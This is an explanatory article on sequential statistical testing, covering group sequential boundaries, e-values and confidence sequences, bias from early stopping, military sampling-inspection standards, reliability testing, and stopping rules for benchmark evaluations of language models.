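In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same, higher limit at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits in 1979 that are very strict at first and then fall. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, instead chose a function that sets how much of the permitted error the test may have used by each stage, and calculated the limits from that. With five equal batches and an overall false rejection rate of 5%, the limits are:

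| Look | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming | Lan and DeMets, imitating O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

In the navy's test, Pocock's rule stops after 200 firings if one design has won at least 118, while O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires 133. After 1,000 firings, Pocock's rule requires 539 wins and O'Brien and Fleming's requires 533, compared with 531 for a test with no earlier looks. O'Brien and Fleming's limits are simpler as counts than as z-scores, because at every look a design must have 33 more wins than half the firings so far.

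The next table, calculated with the normal approximation, shows what each rule offers the navy if A really is better:

| | One test at the end | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking A if it wins 55% of firings | 89% | 82% | 88% |
| Average firings if A wins 55% | 1,000 | 640 | 750 |
| Average firings if A wins 60% | 1,000 | 280 | 440 |

A test with Pocock's rule ends much sooner when the difference is large, but it is more likely to miss a small one. The navy could recover the lost power by planning a longer test. In an example from the University of Washington, a trial with no early looks needs 165 patients in each group. With four looks, O'Brien-Fleming-type limits raise the maximum to 168, and Pocock-type limits raise it to 195.

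Trial statisticians mostly prefer strict early limits because the first patients may be unrepresentative and staff may still be learning the procedure. Pocock came to recommend against his own rule, but it suits experiments where running to the maximum is acceptable and large effects are likely. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies it to evaluating AI models.

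An even simpler rule, which Haybittle and Peto proposed in the 1970s, sets the threshold at a z-score of 3 for every early look and close to the usual 1.96 for the last. This sudden drop can produce odd results. A z-score of 2.8 at the fourth look does not stop the trial, but if the score then falls to 2.1 at the last look, the treatment is judged effective.

The choice of limits can change how many patients a trial needs and when it stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (2025) replanned a completed trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The O'Brien-Fleming-type plan needed 702 patients and would have continued after the second look. The Pocock-type plan needed 838 patients but would have stopped at the second look because the new treatment was doing too little good.

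That was a stop for futility, which needs its own limits. The limits in the table stop a test only when it has found a difference, so two equal designs will usually use all 1,000 firings. Futility limits save observations then, but they also end some tests that would have found a real effect, so the planned maximum has to rise. *Sequential Analysis* recommends calculating the limits for false rejection as if the futility limits did not exist, so that a committee can continue past a futility limit without raising the rate of false rejections.

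### Spending the error allowance

Pocock's limits and O'Brien and Fleming's depend on a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but committees do not always keep to that schedule. DeMets and Lan (1994) explain in *Interim Analysis* that their more flexible method grew out of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. The trial planned seven looks with O'Brien and Fleming's limits. At the sixth, the z-score was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23, and after long discussion the committee stopped the trial almost a year early.

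Critics pointed out that the committee had met on scheduled dates, not after equal numbers of deaths. They also asked what limits would have applied if the committee had called an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets's answer was to fix the rate at which the test uses up its permitted error. Let $t$ be the fraction of the planned information that has arrived, such as the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. Their most popular spending function, for a test of benefit alone with a false rejection rate of 2.5%, is

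$$\alpha^*(t)=2\left\{1-\Phi\left(\frac{2.2414}{\sqrt t}\right)\right\}$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability below a given point on the normal curve. The function starts at zero and reaches 2.5% when $t=1$.

In an example from the University of Washington, 200 deaths are expected during a trial. The first look comes after 58 deaths, so $t=0.29$. The total chance of a false positive may be only 0.003% by then, which gives a limit of 4.00 for the test statistic. At the second look, after 110 deaths, the total may reach 0.25%. The statistician sets the second limit at 2.81 so that the chance of crossing either limit is 0.25% when the drug has no effect. The final limit, 1.97, uses the remaining allowed error. The statistician didn't need to know in advance that the looks would come after 58 and 110 deaths.

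This flexibility helped in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that the investigators proposed to test only for benefit, but the monitoring committee added a limit for harm. By April 1989 there had been 48 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests, about 16% of the total then expected, and 35 of them were among patients taking the drugs. The z-score was −3.22, beyond the limit for harm of −2.97 at that point, so the trial stopped giving patients the two drugs that appeared responsible.

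The guarantee assumes that the results do not influence when the committee looks. A committee could cheat by meeting more often as the z-score approaches the limit. DeMets and Lan report that, with the usual spending functions, more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the false rejection rate. With a badly chosen function, deliberate abuse can double that rate.

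### A fair bet against the null hypothesis

A spending function still needs a planned end, because $t$ is a fraction of the planned total. Anytime-valid methods need neither a total nor a schedule of checks, and their guarantee comes from an argument about gambling.

Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. The gambler may not borrow, so the wealth $W_t$ after $t$ results is never negative. Under the null hypothesis, no plan for when to quit can raise the average final wealth above 1. Now let many such gamblers play, each quitting on reaching 20. If a fraction $q$ of them get there, they alone contribute at least $20q$ to the average, so $q$ cannot exceed 1/20. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general statement in 1939:

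$$P\left(\sup_t W_t\ge\frac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

An experimenter who rejects the null hypothesis only when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has a false rejection rate of at most $\alpha$, however often they check.

The likelihood ratio is the wealth from one such bet. If 5% of the shells in a lot are duds, a fair bet on a dud pays 20 times the stake and a fair bet on a sound shell pays 1/0.95 times. Suppose the gambler thinks the rate is 15% and so puts 15% of the money on a dud and 85% on a sound shell. A dud then multiplies the wealth by 0.15 × 20 = 3 and a sound shell by 0.85/0.95, as in the SPRT. In the earlier run of 27 shells, the ratio ended at 21.03, so this gambler would also have passed 20 times the starting wealth and rejected the lot.

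The inspector could also have stopped for the day after shell 15, with a wealth of 7.11, and resumed a week later. But Ville's inequality limits only the chance of false rejection. To accept lots with a similar guarantee, the inspector needs a second bet, against the hypothesis of 15% duds.

Statisticians now call such winnings an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) traces the idea back to Ville through later work on randomness and the complexity of algorithms. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods built on it, which let an experimenter stop or continue for any reason.

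That freedom applies only to current wealth. If the wealth peaks at 21 and then falls to 3, the peak still justifies rejection at the 5% level, but an experimenter who carries the bet into a different experiment has only 3 to stake. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that statisticians have been careless about this distinction, because Ville's inequality does not by itself justify changing the later experiment.

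### Betting without knowing the effect

A gambler who cannot name an alternative such as 15% can divide the initial stake among many dud rates. Each part grows like its own likelihood ratio, and the total is still a fair bet because it is an average of fair bets. If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, the wealth after $d$ duds in $n$ shells is

$$W_n=\frac{\int_0^1 p^d(1-p)^{n-d}\,dp}{0.05^d\,0.95^{\,n-d}}$$

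With 5 duds in 27 shells, the spread bet is worth 4.4 and the bet on 15% is worth 21, because most of the spread stake was on rates that fit the results poorly. But if the first three shells are all duds, the spread bet is worth 2,000 and the bet on 15% only 27. Spreading the stake does much worse than a single bet when the experimenter could have guessed the effect, and much better when the effect is far from the guess. This spread bet tests whether the rate is exactly 5%, so an inspector who cares only about an excess of duds should spread the stake over rates above 5%.

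The same bets can produce an estimate. The experimenter runs a separate bet against every possible dud rate and keeps the rates for which the wealth is still below 20. The bet against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the true rate stays in the set throughout with at least 95% probability. The sets obtained this way form a confidence sequence. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use this construction and point out that the coverage of an ordinary confidence interval holds only for a number of observations fixed in advance.

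Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces confidence sequences to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins and a 1970 paper by Robbins. Researchers have since used e-values to extend them to cases where the experimenter cannot specify the distribution of the data and may know only that every score lies between 0 and 1.

### The price of checking at any time

For the 5 duds in 27 shells, an exact 95% interval for a sample of fixed size runs from 6.3% to 38.1%. The confidence sequence from the spread bet is about a third wider, running from 3.4% to 46.6%. Only the fixed-size interval excludes a dud rate of 5%, so an inspector who wanted to be able to stop at any time would have to keep testing.

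The loss of precision is similar in the navy's comparison. A standard choice spreads the stake over possible advantages according to a normal curve. If the officers tune the curve to work best at 1,000 firings, the z-score at that point has to reach 3.04, compared with 1.96 for a single test, so a design needs 548 wins instead of 531. The intervals are 55% wider than ordinary ones, and making them equally narrow would take 2.4 times as many observations. However, the officers can check after every firing and continue past 1,000 if the answer is still unclear.

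An ordinary interval narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A confidence sequence must narrow slightly more slowly, however the bets are chosen, because otherwise it would eventually exclude the true value by chance.

An experimenter who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a threshold below $1/\alpha$, which *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate. Stopping earlier is still safe, but checking beyond the maximum may break the guarantee. Extra guarantees make intervals wider. Hait calculates that if an experimenter wants an interval that is valid at all times for each of several equally important subgroups, the overall interval built from them widens by a factor of at least the square root of the number of subgroups, so four subgroups at least double its width.

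Group sequential tests are therefore the better choice when the results will be checked only a few times and someone can plan the total in advance. Anytime-valid methods are worth the extra data they usually need when nobody knows how long testing will last, or when the people running the test can't be trusted to keep to a schedule.

### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Suppose two officers each record 532 wins for A in 1,000 firings. One planned a single test at the end, which requires 531 wins, and declares A the winner. The other followed O'Brien and Fleming's plan, which requires 533, and cannot declare A the winner. Many statisticians find this difference absurd because the data are identical.

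Bayesians have a precise reason to object. If A wins each firing with probability $p$, the probability of a particular sequence with $w$ wins, including the decision to stop there, is

$$p^w(1-p)^{n-w}\times P(\text{stop here}\mid\text{results so far})$$

The last factor depends on the results but not on $p$, so it cancels when a Bayesian compares different values of $p$. The posterior, meaning the probabilities after seeing the data, is the same for both officers. Anscombe (1963) argued along these lines in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same name. He thought that operating characteristics were inappropriate for interpreting experimental data and that statisticians should follow the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data is in the likelihood. Some evaluators work this way today. For example, the rule in *Knowing When to Stop*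 (Pilditch, 2026) ends an evaluation of a language model once the Bayesian interval is narrow enough.

Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs in the long run, reply that an experimenter can exploit this indifference. With a flat starting distribution, a Bayesian's 95% interval for A's win rate is nearly the same as the ordinary confidence interval. An experimenter who keeps firing until that interval excludes 50% will always succeed eventually, even if the designs are equally good.

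A Bayesian who treats equality as a hypothesis to be tested has better protection. The Bayes factor divides the average probability of the data under the alternative by their probability under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is fully specified, the Bayes factor is a fair bet of the kind described above, so Ville's inequality gives it at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when that hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is less specific, this protection can fail. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical reforms, calls the idea that Bayes factors are generally immune to stopping rules "folklore" that holds only under specific conditions.

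The Bayes factor also depends on the starting distribution. For the 532 wins, an alternative spread evenly over all win rates gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favour of equal designs. If the alternative covers only rates from 45% to 55%, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the designs differ. Neither figure depends on how often the officers looked, but a manufacturer and a navy could disagree about which alternative to use.

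Both sides accept the mathematics. Anscombe's side wants to know how strongly these 532 wins support A, and the stopping rule does not affect that if the starting distribution is acceptable. A buyer or regulator who will judge many products also needs to know how often the procedure will pass a bad one. The person who decides when to stop may profit from the verdict, so the buyer has good reason to insist on error rates that account for the stopping rule.

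### Why early winners look too good

Stopping early also distorts the estimate. Suppose A's true win rate is 55% and the navy uses Pocock's limits. The test can end in A's favour after 200 firings only if A has won at least 118, or 59%. This happens in about one test in seven, and in those tests A's recorded win rate averages 60.5%, which puts its advantage over an even chance at 10.5 percentage points instead of the true 5.

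The limits let the test stop when luck has favoured A and make it continue when luck has not, so further firings dilute A's bad luck but not the good luck that ended the test. Anytime-valid methods do not prevent the resulting bias. A confidence sequence still contains the true value with the stated probability when the test stops, but its midpoint tends to be too high after a stop in A's favour.

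Statisticians can correct the estimated win rate in several ways. One way starts by ranking the possible results by strength. *Sequential Analysis* describes the most widely recommended ranking, which counts an earlier stop as stronger evidence and orders tests that stopped at the same look by z-score. The corrected estimate of A's win rate is the value at which a result at least as strong as the observed one would occur half the time. Across all tests, this estimate is too high as often as it is too low. But the correction doesn't change the estimate from a test that stopped at the first look, so 121 wins in 200 firings would still give 60.5%.

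Another correction considers only tests that stopped at the same look. Tests that stopped after 200 firings would average 121 wins if the true win rate were about 55%, so that is the corrected estimate. The method fails near the stopping limit. For example, no win rate gives an average of 118 wins among tests that all have at least 118, because some will have more. An experimenter who needs an accurate estimate as well as a verdict does better to set a minimum number of observations or continue testing after the verdict.

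*Sequential Analysis* recommends publishing the uncorrected estimate alongside any corrected one, because the errors in uncorrected estimates largely cancel when someone combines many studies. Tests that stop early give exaggerated results from small samples, while tests that run longer give slightly low results from larger samples. Weighting each test by its sample size balances these errors, because Wald's identity implies that total wins divided by total firings approaches the true win rate as tests accumulate. This works only if the analyst includes every test, and tests that end without a winner are the most likely to go unpublished.

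## Did industry and the armed services adopt sequential sampling?

The American armed services adopted sequential sampling, mostly in a form that tested items in batches rather than one at a time. Their inspection standard offered multiple sampling in up to seven stages, alongside single and double sampling. For ordinary goods, single sampling was usually preferred because it was the simplest plan, and testing fewer items did not always mean less work. Sequential plans were more useful where each trial was expensive or where results already arrived one at a time.

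### Manuals for people who were not statisticians

Few American firms used statistical quality control before the war, although Bell's engineers had promoted it through the engineering societies. A textbook's historical *Introduction* explains that most engineers thought their own situation was different and that industry employed few statisticians. Inspectors who had never used Dodge and Romig's tables were unlikely to calculate likelihood ratios, so the SRG had to give them procedures they could follow without knowing the theory.

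The Statistical Research Group's *Sequential analysis of statistical data* (1945), the published version of its report on applications, was a loose-leaf volume with tables and diagrams. Its seven sections are organized by the type of problem the user has. One covers accepting or rejecting goods when each item is classed only as good or bad. The next uses the same kind of result to choose between two methods or products, which was the navy's original problem with its projectiles. Another covers measured qualities, such as strength, that have to meet a standard.

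Wald's textbook was more demanding than the manual. Peisakoff and Tukey (1950) warned in a review for the American Mathematical Society that even the main text requires calculus, and the mathematical appendix has some 40 pages on random walks alone. In 1948 the SRG published *Sampling Inspection*, which combined procedures and tables for single, double and sequential sampling.

The Quartermaster Corps, which bought the army's clothing and equipment, had far more goods to test than its Philadelphia laboratory could handle, so it arranged for testing at the manufacturers' plants. The Quartermaster General issued *Sampling for quality control (inspectors' edition)* in June 1945. Sampling had therefore reached ordinary inspectors by the end of the war, but the manual's existence doesn't show that they used Wald's test.

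### Three kinds of plan in one standard

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), known as MIL-STD-105D, was mandatory for the army, navy, air force and Defense Supply Agency. It replaced a 1961 version, and British and Canadian representatives helped write it. Its plans were for goods, maintenance work, records and office procedures. The army also covered single, double and multiple sampling in a handbook for ammunition designers, *Inspection Aspects of Artillery Ammunition Design*.

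The inspector chooses a plan using the lot size and the acceptable quality level (AQL), which is the highest average defect rate that the buyer considers satisfactory. The contract specifies the AQL. One table converts the lot size into a code letter, and another gives the sample size and the acceptance and rejection numbers for that letter and AQL.

This is easier than specifying an SPRT, but the buyer names only a good defect rate and never has to name a bad one. How well the plan catches bad lots then depends on the sample size, so the Department of Defense warned buyers to check the operating characteristic curve. For an isolated lot, it recommended choosing a plan by the defect rate at which the plan would accept a lot only 5% or 10% of the time.

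For most combinations of code letter and AQL, the inspector could choose a single, double or multiple plan with roughly the same operating characteristic curve. Compared with the single plan's sample, each sample is about 63% as large in a double plan and about a quarter as large in a multiple plan.

### A seven-stage plan beside Wald's test

The Defense Personnel Support Center's *DPSC Manual 4155.18* (1984) taught these plans to inspectors of food for the armed services. One example has an acceptable quality level (AQL) of 1% and tests items in groups of 13. The corresponding single plan tests 50 items and allows one defective. It accepts 91% of lots in which 1% of items are defective and about 10% of lots in which 7.6% are.

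An SPRT designed for those two defect rates and the same risks has these lines:

$$d_{\text{accept}}=0.0329n-1.05,\qquad d_{\text{reject}}=0.0329n+1.10$$

Rounding them to whole numbers after every 13 items gives limits to compare with the military plan:

| Items tested | Accept at or below: military plan | Accept at or below: SPRT | Reject at or above: military plan | Reject at or above: SPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
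| 13 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| 26 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| 39 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 78 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 91 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The acceptance limits agree for the first six groups. The rejection limits also start out the same, but in the military plan they stop rising at 3, so the gap between acceptance and rejection closes and the inspector must decide by the 91st item. The plan is in effect an SPRT modified so that the inspector checks the count only after each group and the test has a maximum length.

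The manual also gives the double plan for this AQL and code letter. The inspector tests 32 items, accepts the lot if none are defective and rejects it if two or more are. If exactly one is defective, the inspector tests another 32 and accepts the lot only if they are all good. Adding up the probabilities of every possible outcome gives:

| | Single | Double | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a lot with 1% defective | 91% | 89% | 92% |
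| Chance of accepting a lot with 8% defective | 8.3% | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Average items tested, 1% defective | 50 | 39 | 47 |
| Average items tested, 8% defective | 50 | 38 | 31 |
| Most items tested | 50 | 64 | 91 |

The multiple plan needs the fewest items on bad lots, but on good lots it needs more than the double plan. The Department of Defense noted this exception, which arises when the matching single plan allows exactly one defective item. The SPRT's lines allow acceptance after about 32 good items, which is where the double plan's first sample ends. Under the multiple plan, the inspector works in groups of 13, so 26 items are too few to accept the lot and the next chance to stop is at 39.

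Multiple sampling saves more testing when the plan allows more defectives. Under another plan in the manual, inspectors test groups of 8, up to a total of 56, instead of a single sample of 32. If 6.5% of the items are defective, the AQL for that plan, they test about 20 items on average, a saving of 36%.

A later revision of the standard, *MIL-STD-105E*, kept the AQL. Inspectors who want to decide after every item have separate standards, and ISO published an edition of its sequential plans as recently as 2017.

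### When the supplier is on trial

The military standard also had stopping rules that applied to whole lots instead of single items and changed how strict inspection was. Inspection started at a normal level and was tightened if the inspector rejected two of five consecutive lots. It returned to normal after five acceptances in a row. If ten consecutive lots remained on tightened inspection, the buyer was supposed to stop inspecting under the standard until the supplier improved the goods.

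A supplier with a good record could earn reduced inspection, which used smaller samples. But the Defense Personnel Support Center discouraged its inspectors from using reduced inspection because of the high risks.

Brown and Rutemiller report in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics* that critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, found the switching rules too severe on goods of acceptable quality. Under the 50-item plan, a factory whose goods are exactly at the AQL of 1% has about 9% of its lots rejected. The chance of at least two rejections in any given five lots is nearly 7%, so a factory that delivers every week will eventually face tightened inspection even if its quality stays acceptable.

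### Why single samples stayed common

The Department of Defense expected inspectors to weigh the average number of items tested against the administrative difficulty of each type of plan. It noted that single sampling is usually easier to administer and cheaper per item.

The examples above allow a rough calculation of this trade-off for lots at the AQL. With the double plan, the inspector goes back for a second sample from 23% of lots and tests about 10.5 fewer items on average than with the single plan, so the double plan is cheaper unless going back costs as much as testing 45 items. With the multiple plan in groups of 13, the inspector takes 2.6 extra samples on average to save about 3 items, which is worthwhile only if each extra sample costs little more than testing one item. The plan in groups of 8 breaks even when an extra sample costs as much as testing about 7 items.

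In a warehouse, drawing another sample could mean bringing back the forklift, then unstacking and restacking boxes. If that was too much trouble, the Defense Personnel Support Center told inspectors to draw the largest possible sample at the start and open the cases as needed. In the plan with groups of 13, this means taking 91 items out of the stacks instead of 50. The inspector still saves on examination, but the larger sample adds handling, which may be most of the work for a canned product whose label takes seconds to check.

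Inspectors who drew all the items at once also had to mark each item's group before anyone examined it, because the verdict can depend on the order of the items. Otherwise, someone could move a defective item into a later group, deliberately or by accident, and change the result.

The records become more complicated when defects differ in seriousness. In one of the Center's examples, the inspector checks the same items for minor defects in groups of 8 and for major defects in groups of 13. If the lot passes for minor defects after 16 items, the inspector must keep looking for major defects until at least item 39 but must not record any more minor ones. The Center says that recording them "violates the doctrine of statistical sampling". The instruction is statistically sound, but it must have seemed odd to inspectors who could still see minor defects.

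The Center also wanted its inspectors to learn about quality. According to its manual, inspectors ordinarily use single sampling because it gives the most information at the least cost when quality is close to the AQL. The Center considered double or multiple sampling feasible when past records showed that a plant's goods were markedly better or worse than the AQL.

For the same reason, inspectors generally had to finish a single sample, or the first group of a longer plan, even after finding enough defects to reject the lot. They could stop early if the goods were moving past them, or if a fault such as a wrong label was bound to appear on every item. The Center was thus usually willing to have inspectors continue even when the verdict was already certain. Dodge and Romig had treated the defect count as a way to decide whether to accept a lot, but a buyer with a long-term supplier also wants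 to estimate the quality of the supplier's goods.

In his encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Armitage noted that sequential methods need results to arrive without too much delay, so they would be useless for a policy whose effects take five years to appear. He also thought the great variation in sample size could be a serious drawback. An inspection office has to decide how many people to employ before it knows which lots will need 39 items and which will need 91. Armitage thought the theory developed after the war had perhaps advanced further than its practical applications.

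### Errors on punched cards

Some work arrives as a continuous stream with no natural lots to accept or reject. Girshick (1948) described a family of sequential plans for this case in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, building on work Wald and Wolfowitz published in 1945. The Census Bureau was already using one of these plans to control errors in coding and card punching.

Girshick had developed such a plan for the Bureau's Foreign Trade Division while he worked there. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) describes the plan. A checker examines one card chosen at random from every 20 until finding 16 cards with errors. If this takes at least 400 sampled cards, the work is acceptable, and the checker starts again with one card in every 50.

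If the sixteenth error comes sooner, the checker examines a stretch of the following cards in full. Suppose it comes after 300 sampled cards, which is 100 short of 400. The checker then examines the next 100 × 20 = 2,000 cards and returns to sampling one in 20. If the checkers correct every error they find, the average share of bad cards left over the long run cannot exceed

$$\frac{19}{20}\times\frac{16}{400}=3.8\%$$

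The limit holds even if the punching is erratic, but it applies to the average, so errors can still cluster in one part of the work.

The plan required little checking of good operators. Their average error rate almost never exceeded 2%. At that rate, the sixteenth error comes after an average of 800 sampled cards, and fewer than 1% of sampling rounds would lead to a full check.

Girshick also considered a plan based on one line of Wald's chart, in which full checking begins when the number of errors rises to the line. If production is stable, this plan needs the least inspection for a given limit on outgoing errors. But he advised against it where large variations in quality matter, because the count can be far below the line after a long stretch of good quality.

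For example, suppose the line starts at 3 errors and rises by 2 for every 100 sampled cards. After 2,000 sampled cards, an operator with a 1% error rate has about 20 errors, while the line is at 43. If the error rate then jumps to 5%, the count closes the gap by only 3 errors per 100 sampled cards. The checker must sample about 770 more cards to detect the change. Since only one card in 20 is sampled, the operator produces more than 15,000 cards in that time. To shorten this delay, Girshick added Wald's lower line. When the count meets that line, the checker accepts the work so far and restarts the count from zero, so a new problem is detected sooner after a long run of good work.

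### Failures against hours

A sequential rule suits reliability testing better than it suits sorting boxes, because equipment that is already running produces evidence every hour without anyone having to fetch another sample. Epstein and Sobel applied Wald's test to the times between failures, and the American military standard MIL-STD-781 and its handbook later made such plans standard.

Suppose a radio fails at random at a constant rate, and a technician repairs it after each failure. Let $\theta_0$ be a good average time between failures, $\theta_1$ a bad one, $T$ the total running time and $r$ the number of failures. The likelihood ratio is

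$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{\theta_0}{\theta_1}\right)^r e^{-T(1/\theta_1-1/\theta_0)}$$

If 300 hours is good and 100 hours is bad, this becomes $3^r e^{-T/150}$. Each failure triples the ratio, as each dud did in the shell example, and every 165 hours of running divides it by three. With both error probabilities at 10%, Wald's limits are 9 and 1/9.

As with shells, the test needs a maximum. The following plan ends at the eighth failure or after 1,318 hours, whichever comes first:

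| Failures so far | Accept at hour | Reject if the last failure came by hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | – |
| 1 | 494 | – |
| 2 | 659 | – |
| 3 | 824 | 165 |
| 4 | 989 | 330 |
| 5 | 1,154 | 494 |
| 6 | 1,318 | 659 |
| 7 | 1,318 | 824 |
| 8 | – | any time |

Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives a false rejection rate of 8.8% and a false acceptance rate of 10.8%. The false acceptance rate is slightly above its 10% limit, so a buyer who insisted on that limit would have to require a little more running time before acceptance.

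A fixed test with similar risks runs for 930 hours and allows five failures. The fairest comparison again lets the tester stop that test once the sixth failure has settled the result:

| | Sequential plan | Fixed test, stopped at the sixth failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours, good radio | 596 | 912 |
| Average hours, bad radio | 461 | 583 |
| Maximum hours | 1,318 | 930 |

The sequential plan saves about a third of the time on a good radio and a fifth on a bad one, but the laboratory has to keep its equipment free for up to 1,318 hours.

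Testing several radios at once shortens the wait. Ten radios accumulate 1,318 hours in five and a half days, and the table applies to their combined running time and failures. This works only if the failure rate stays constant as the radios age. If a part usually wears out after 500 hours, ten new radios run for 132 hours each will probably all pass, though one radio run for 1,318 hours would have revealed the fault.

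The Defense Department also looked for ways to use its ordinary inspection tables for life and reliability testing. Goode (1965) adapted the tables in *Factors and Procedures for Applying MIL-STD-105D Sampling Plans*, which let engineers use a system that many contractors already knew.

The army still found sequential testing attractive for expensive weapons. Willard used it in *Pershing II Follow-On Test* to reduce the size of a test programme for the Pershing II ballistic missile. Each test firing uses up a missile, so even a small reduction in the number of trials can justify the extra planning.

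## When can an evaluation of a language model stop?

Evaluators test what a language model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines a trial as a single run of the model. A model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so evaluators often ask each question several times and average the scores. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) with 200 questions, each asked ten times, takes 2,000 trials.

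The number of trials grows quickly. Pilditch, a researcher at the institute, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each and five repeats, which takes a million trials for one model. A single trial can also take hours if the task is long. According to AISI, some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Test questions differ in difficulty, whereas any shell from a lot is as good as another for testing. A model's score therefore depends on which questions the evaluator asks, as well as on chance in the model's answers. Repeating the same questions averages out the chance in the answers, but only adding new questions reduces the error that comes from the choice of questions.

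### A score, a comparison or a verdict

Arviv and colleagues list six stopping rules for evaluators. Most of them are meant for measuring a score precisely, deciding which of two models is better, or deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold.

An evaluator who wants a precise score stops when the interval around it is narrow enough. If the trials are independent and the model succeeds with probability $p$, a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points takes

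$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.025^2}$$

trials. That is about 1,537 at a success rate of 50% and 553 at 10%. No stopping rule can do much better, because the width depends only on the success rate and the number of trials. What the evaluator can save is the cost of not knowing the rate. Someone who plans 1,537 trials to be safe, and finds that the model succeeds 10% of the time, can stop after about 553.

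A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) can reach a verdict in far fewer trials than a fixed-sample test. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model succeeds at more than 20% of certain tasks. An SPRT that distinguishes 17.5% from 22.5%, with both error rates at 5%, takes about 32 trials on average if the model's true rate is 50%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates takes about 690. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the SPRT takes about 570 trials on average and is about equally likely to reach either verdict.

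When comparing two models, the number of questions needed depends on the gap in their accuracy. Suppose both models answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. A fixed-sample test with a false rejection rate of 5% and a 90% chance of finding a real difference needs about 200 questions if the models are 10 percentage points apart, but about 5,200 if they are 2 points apart. Evaluators rarely know the gap beforehand, so they have good reason to check the results as they arrive.

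### Stopping early on a leaderboard

Arviv and colleagues at IBM tried all three aims on the Open VLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that answer questions about images. They used the recorded answers of 206 models to work out when each evaluation could have stopped. The benchmark had about 14,400 examples from six datasets, and a model's overall score was the plain average of its six dataset scores. Each evaluation started with 600 examples and continued in batches of 100, with Pocock's limits to allow for the repeated looks.

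On average, reaching an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points took 20% of the examples, which is the source of the 80% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. Plus or minus 3 points took about 15% of the examples, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half. Using the whole benchmark gave an interval of about plus or minus 1.35 points.

Most of that reduction comes from accepting a wider interval. An evaluator who wanted plus or minus 2.5 points could have drawn 1,537 examples in equal shares from the six datasets, without any stopping rule. That sample leaves out 89% of the benchmark and guarantees the width for any model, because sampling variance is greatest at a score of 50%. The sequential method used about 2,880 examples. The correction for repeated looks is enough to explain the difference, because the same interval takes about 2,860 examples with Pocock's limit for 20 looks.

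That correction makes little difference when the aim is a precise score. Checking results repeatedly is risky because an evaluator may stop when luck has favoured one side. But at scores near 50%, the interval's width is almost the same whether or not luck has raised the score, so stopping when the interval is narrow hardly selects lucky runs.

A diminishing-returns rule, which stops when further examples barely narrow the interval, saved 44% and lost only 0.132 points of precision. It lost so little because the benchmark's examples are spread unevenly across its datasets. Arviv and colleagues list 7,299 examples in the largest dataset, about half the total, but that dataset counts for only a sixth of the overall score. The three smallest datasets hold a fifth of the examples but, if scores vary equally within each dataset, account for 73% of the variance in the overall score when the evaluator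 uses every example. Once the evaluator has used up those three, the thousands of remaining examples add little precision. Arviv and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders should enlarge the small, variable datasets.

The comparisons covered 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50, and each stopped when one model was significantly better. If the models were more than 2 points apart, stopping early usually avoided using at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. Many of these close comparisons could stop sooner if the evaluator treated models within 2 points of each other as equivalent.

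The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. This comparison is a weak test of the stopping rule, because the sequential method could use up to twelve times as many examples. Users can detect the fixed sample's failures by calculating a confidence interval for the difference and checking whether it includes zero, although Arviv and colleagues argue that these failures are invisible to them.

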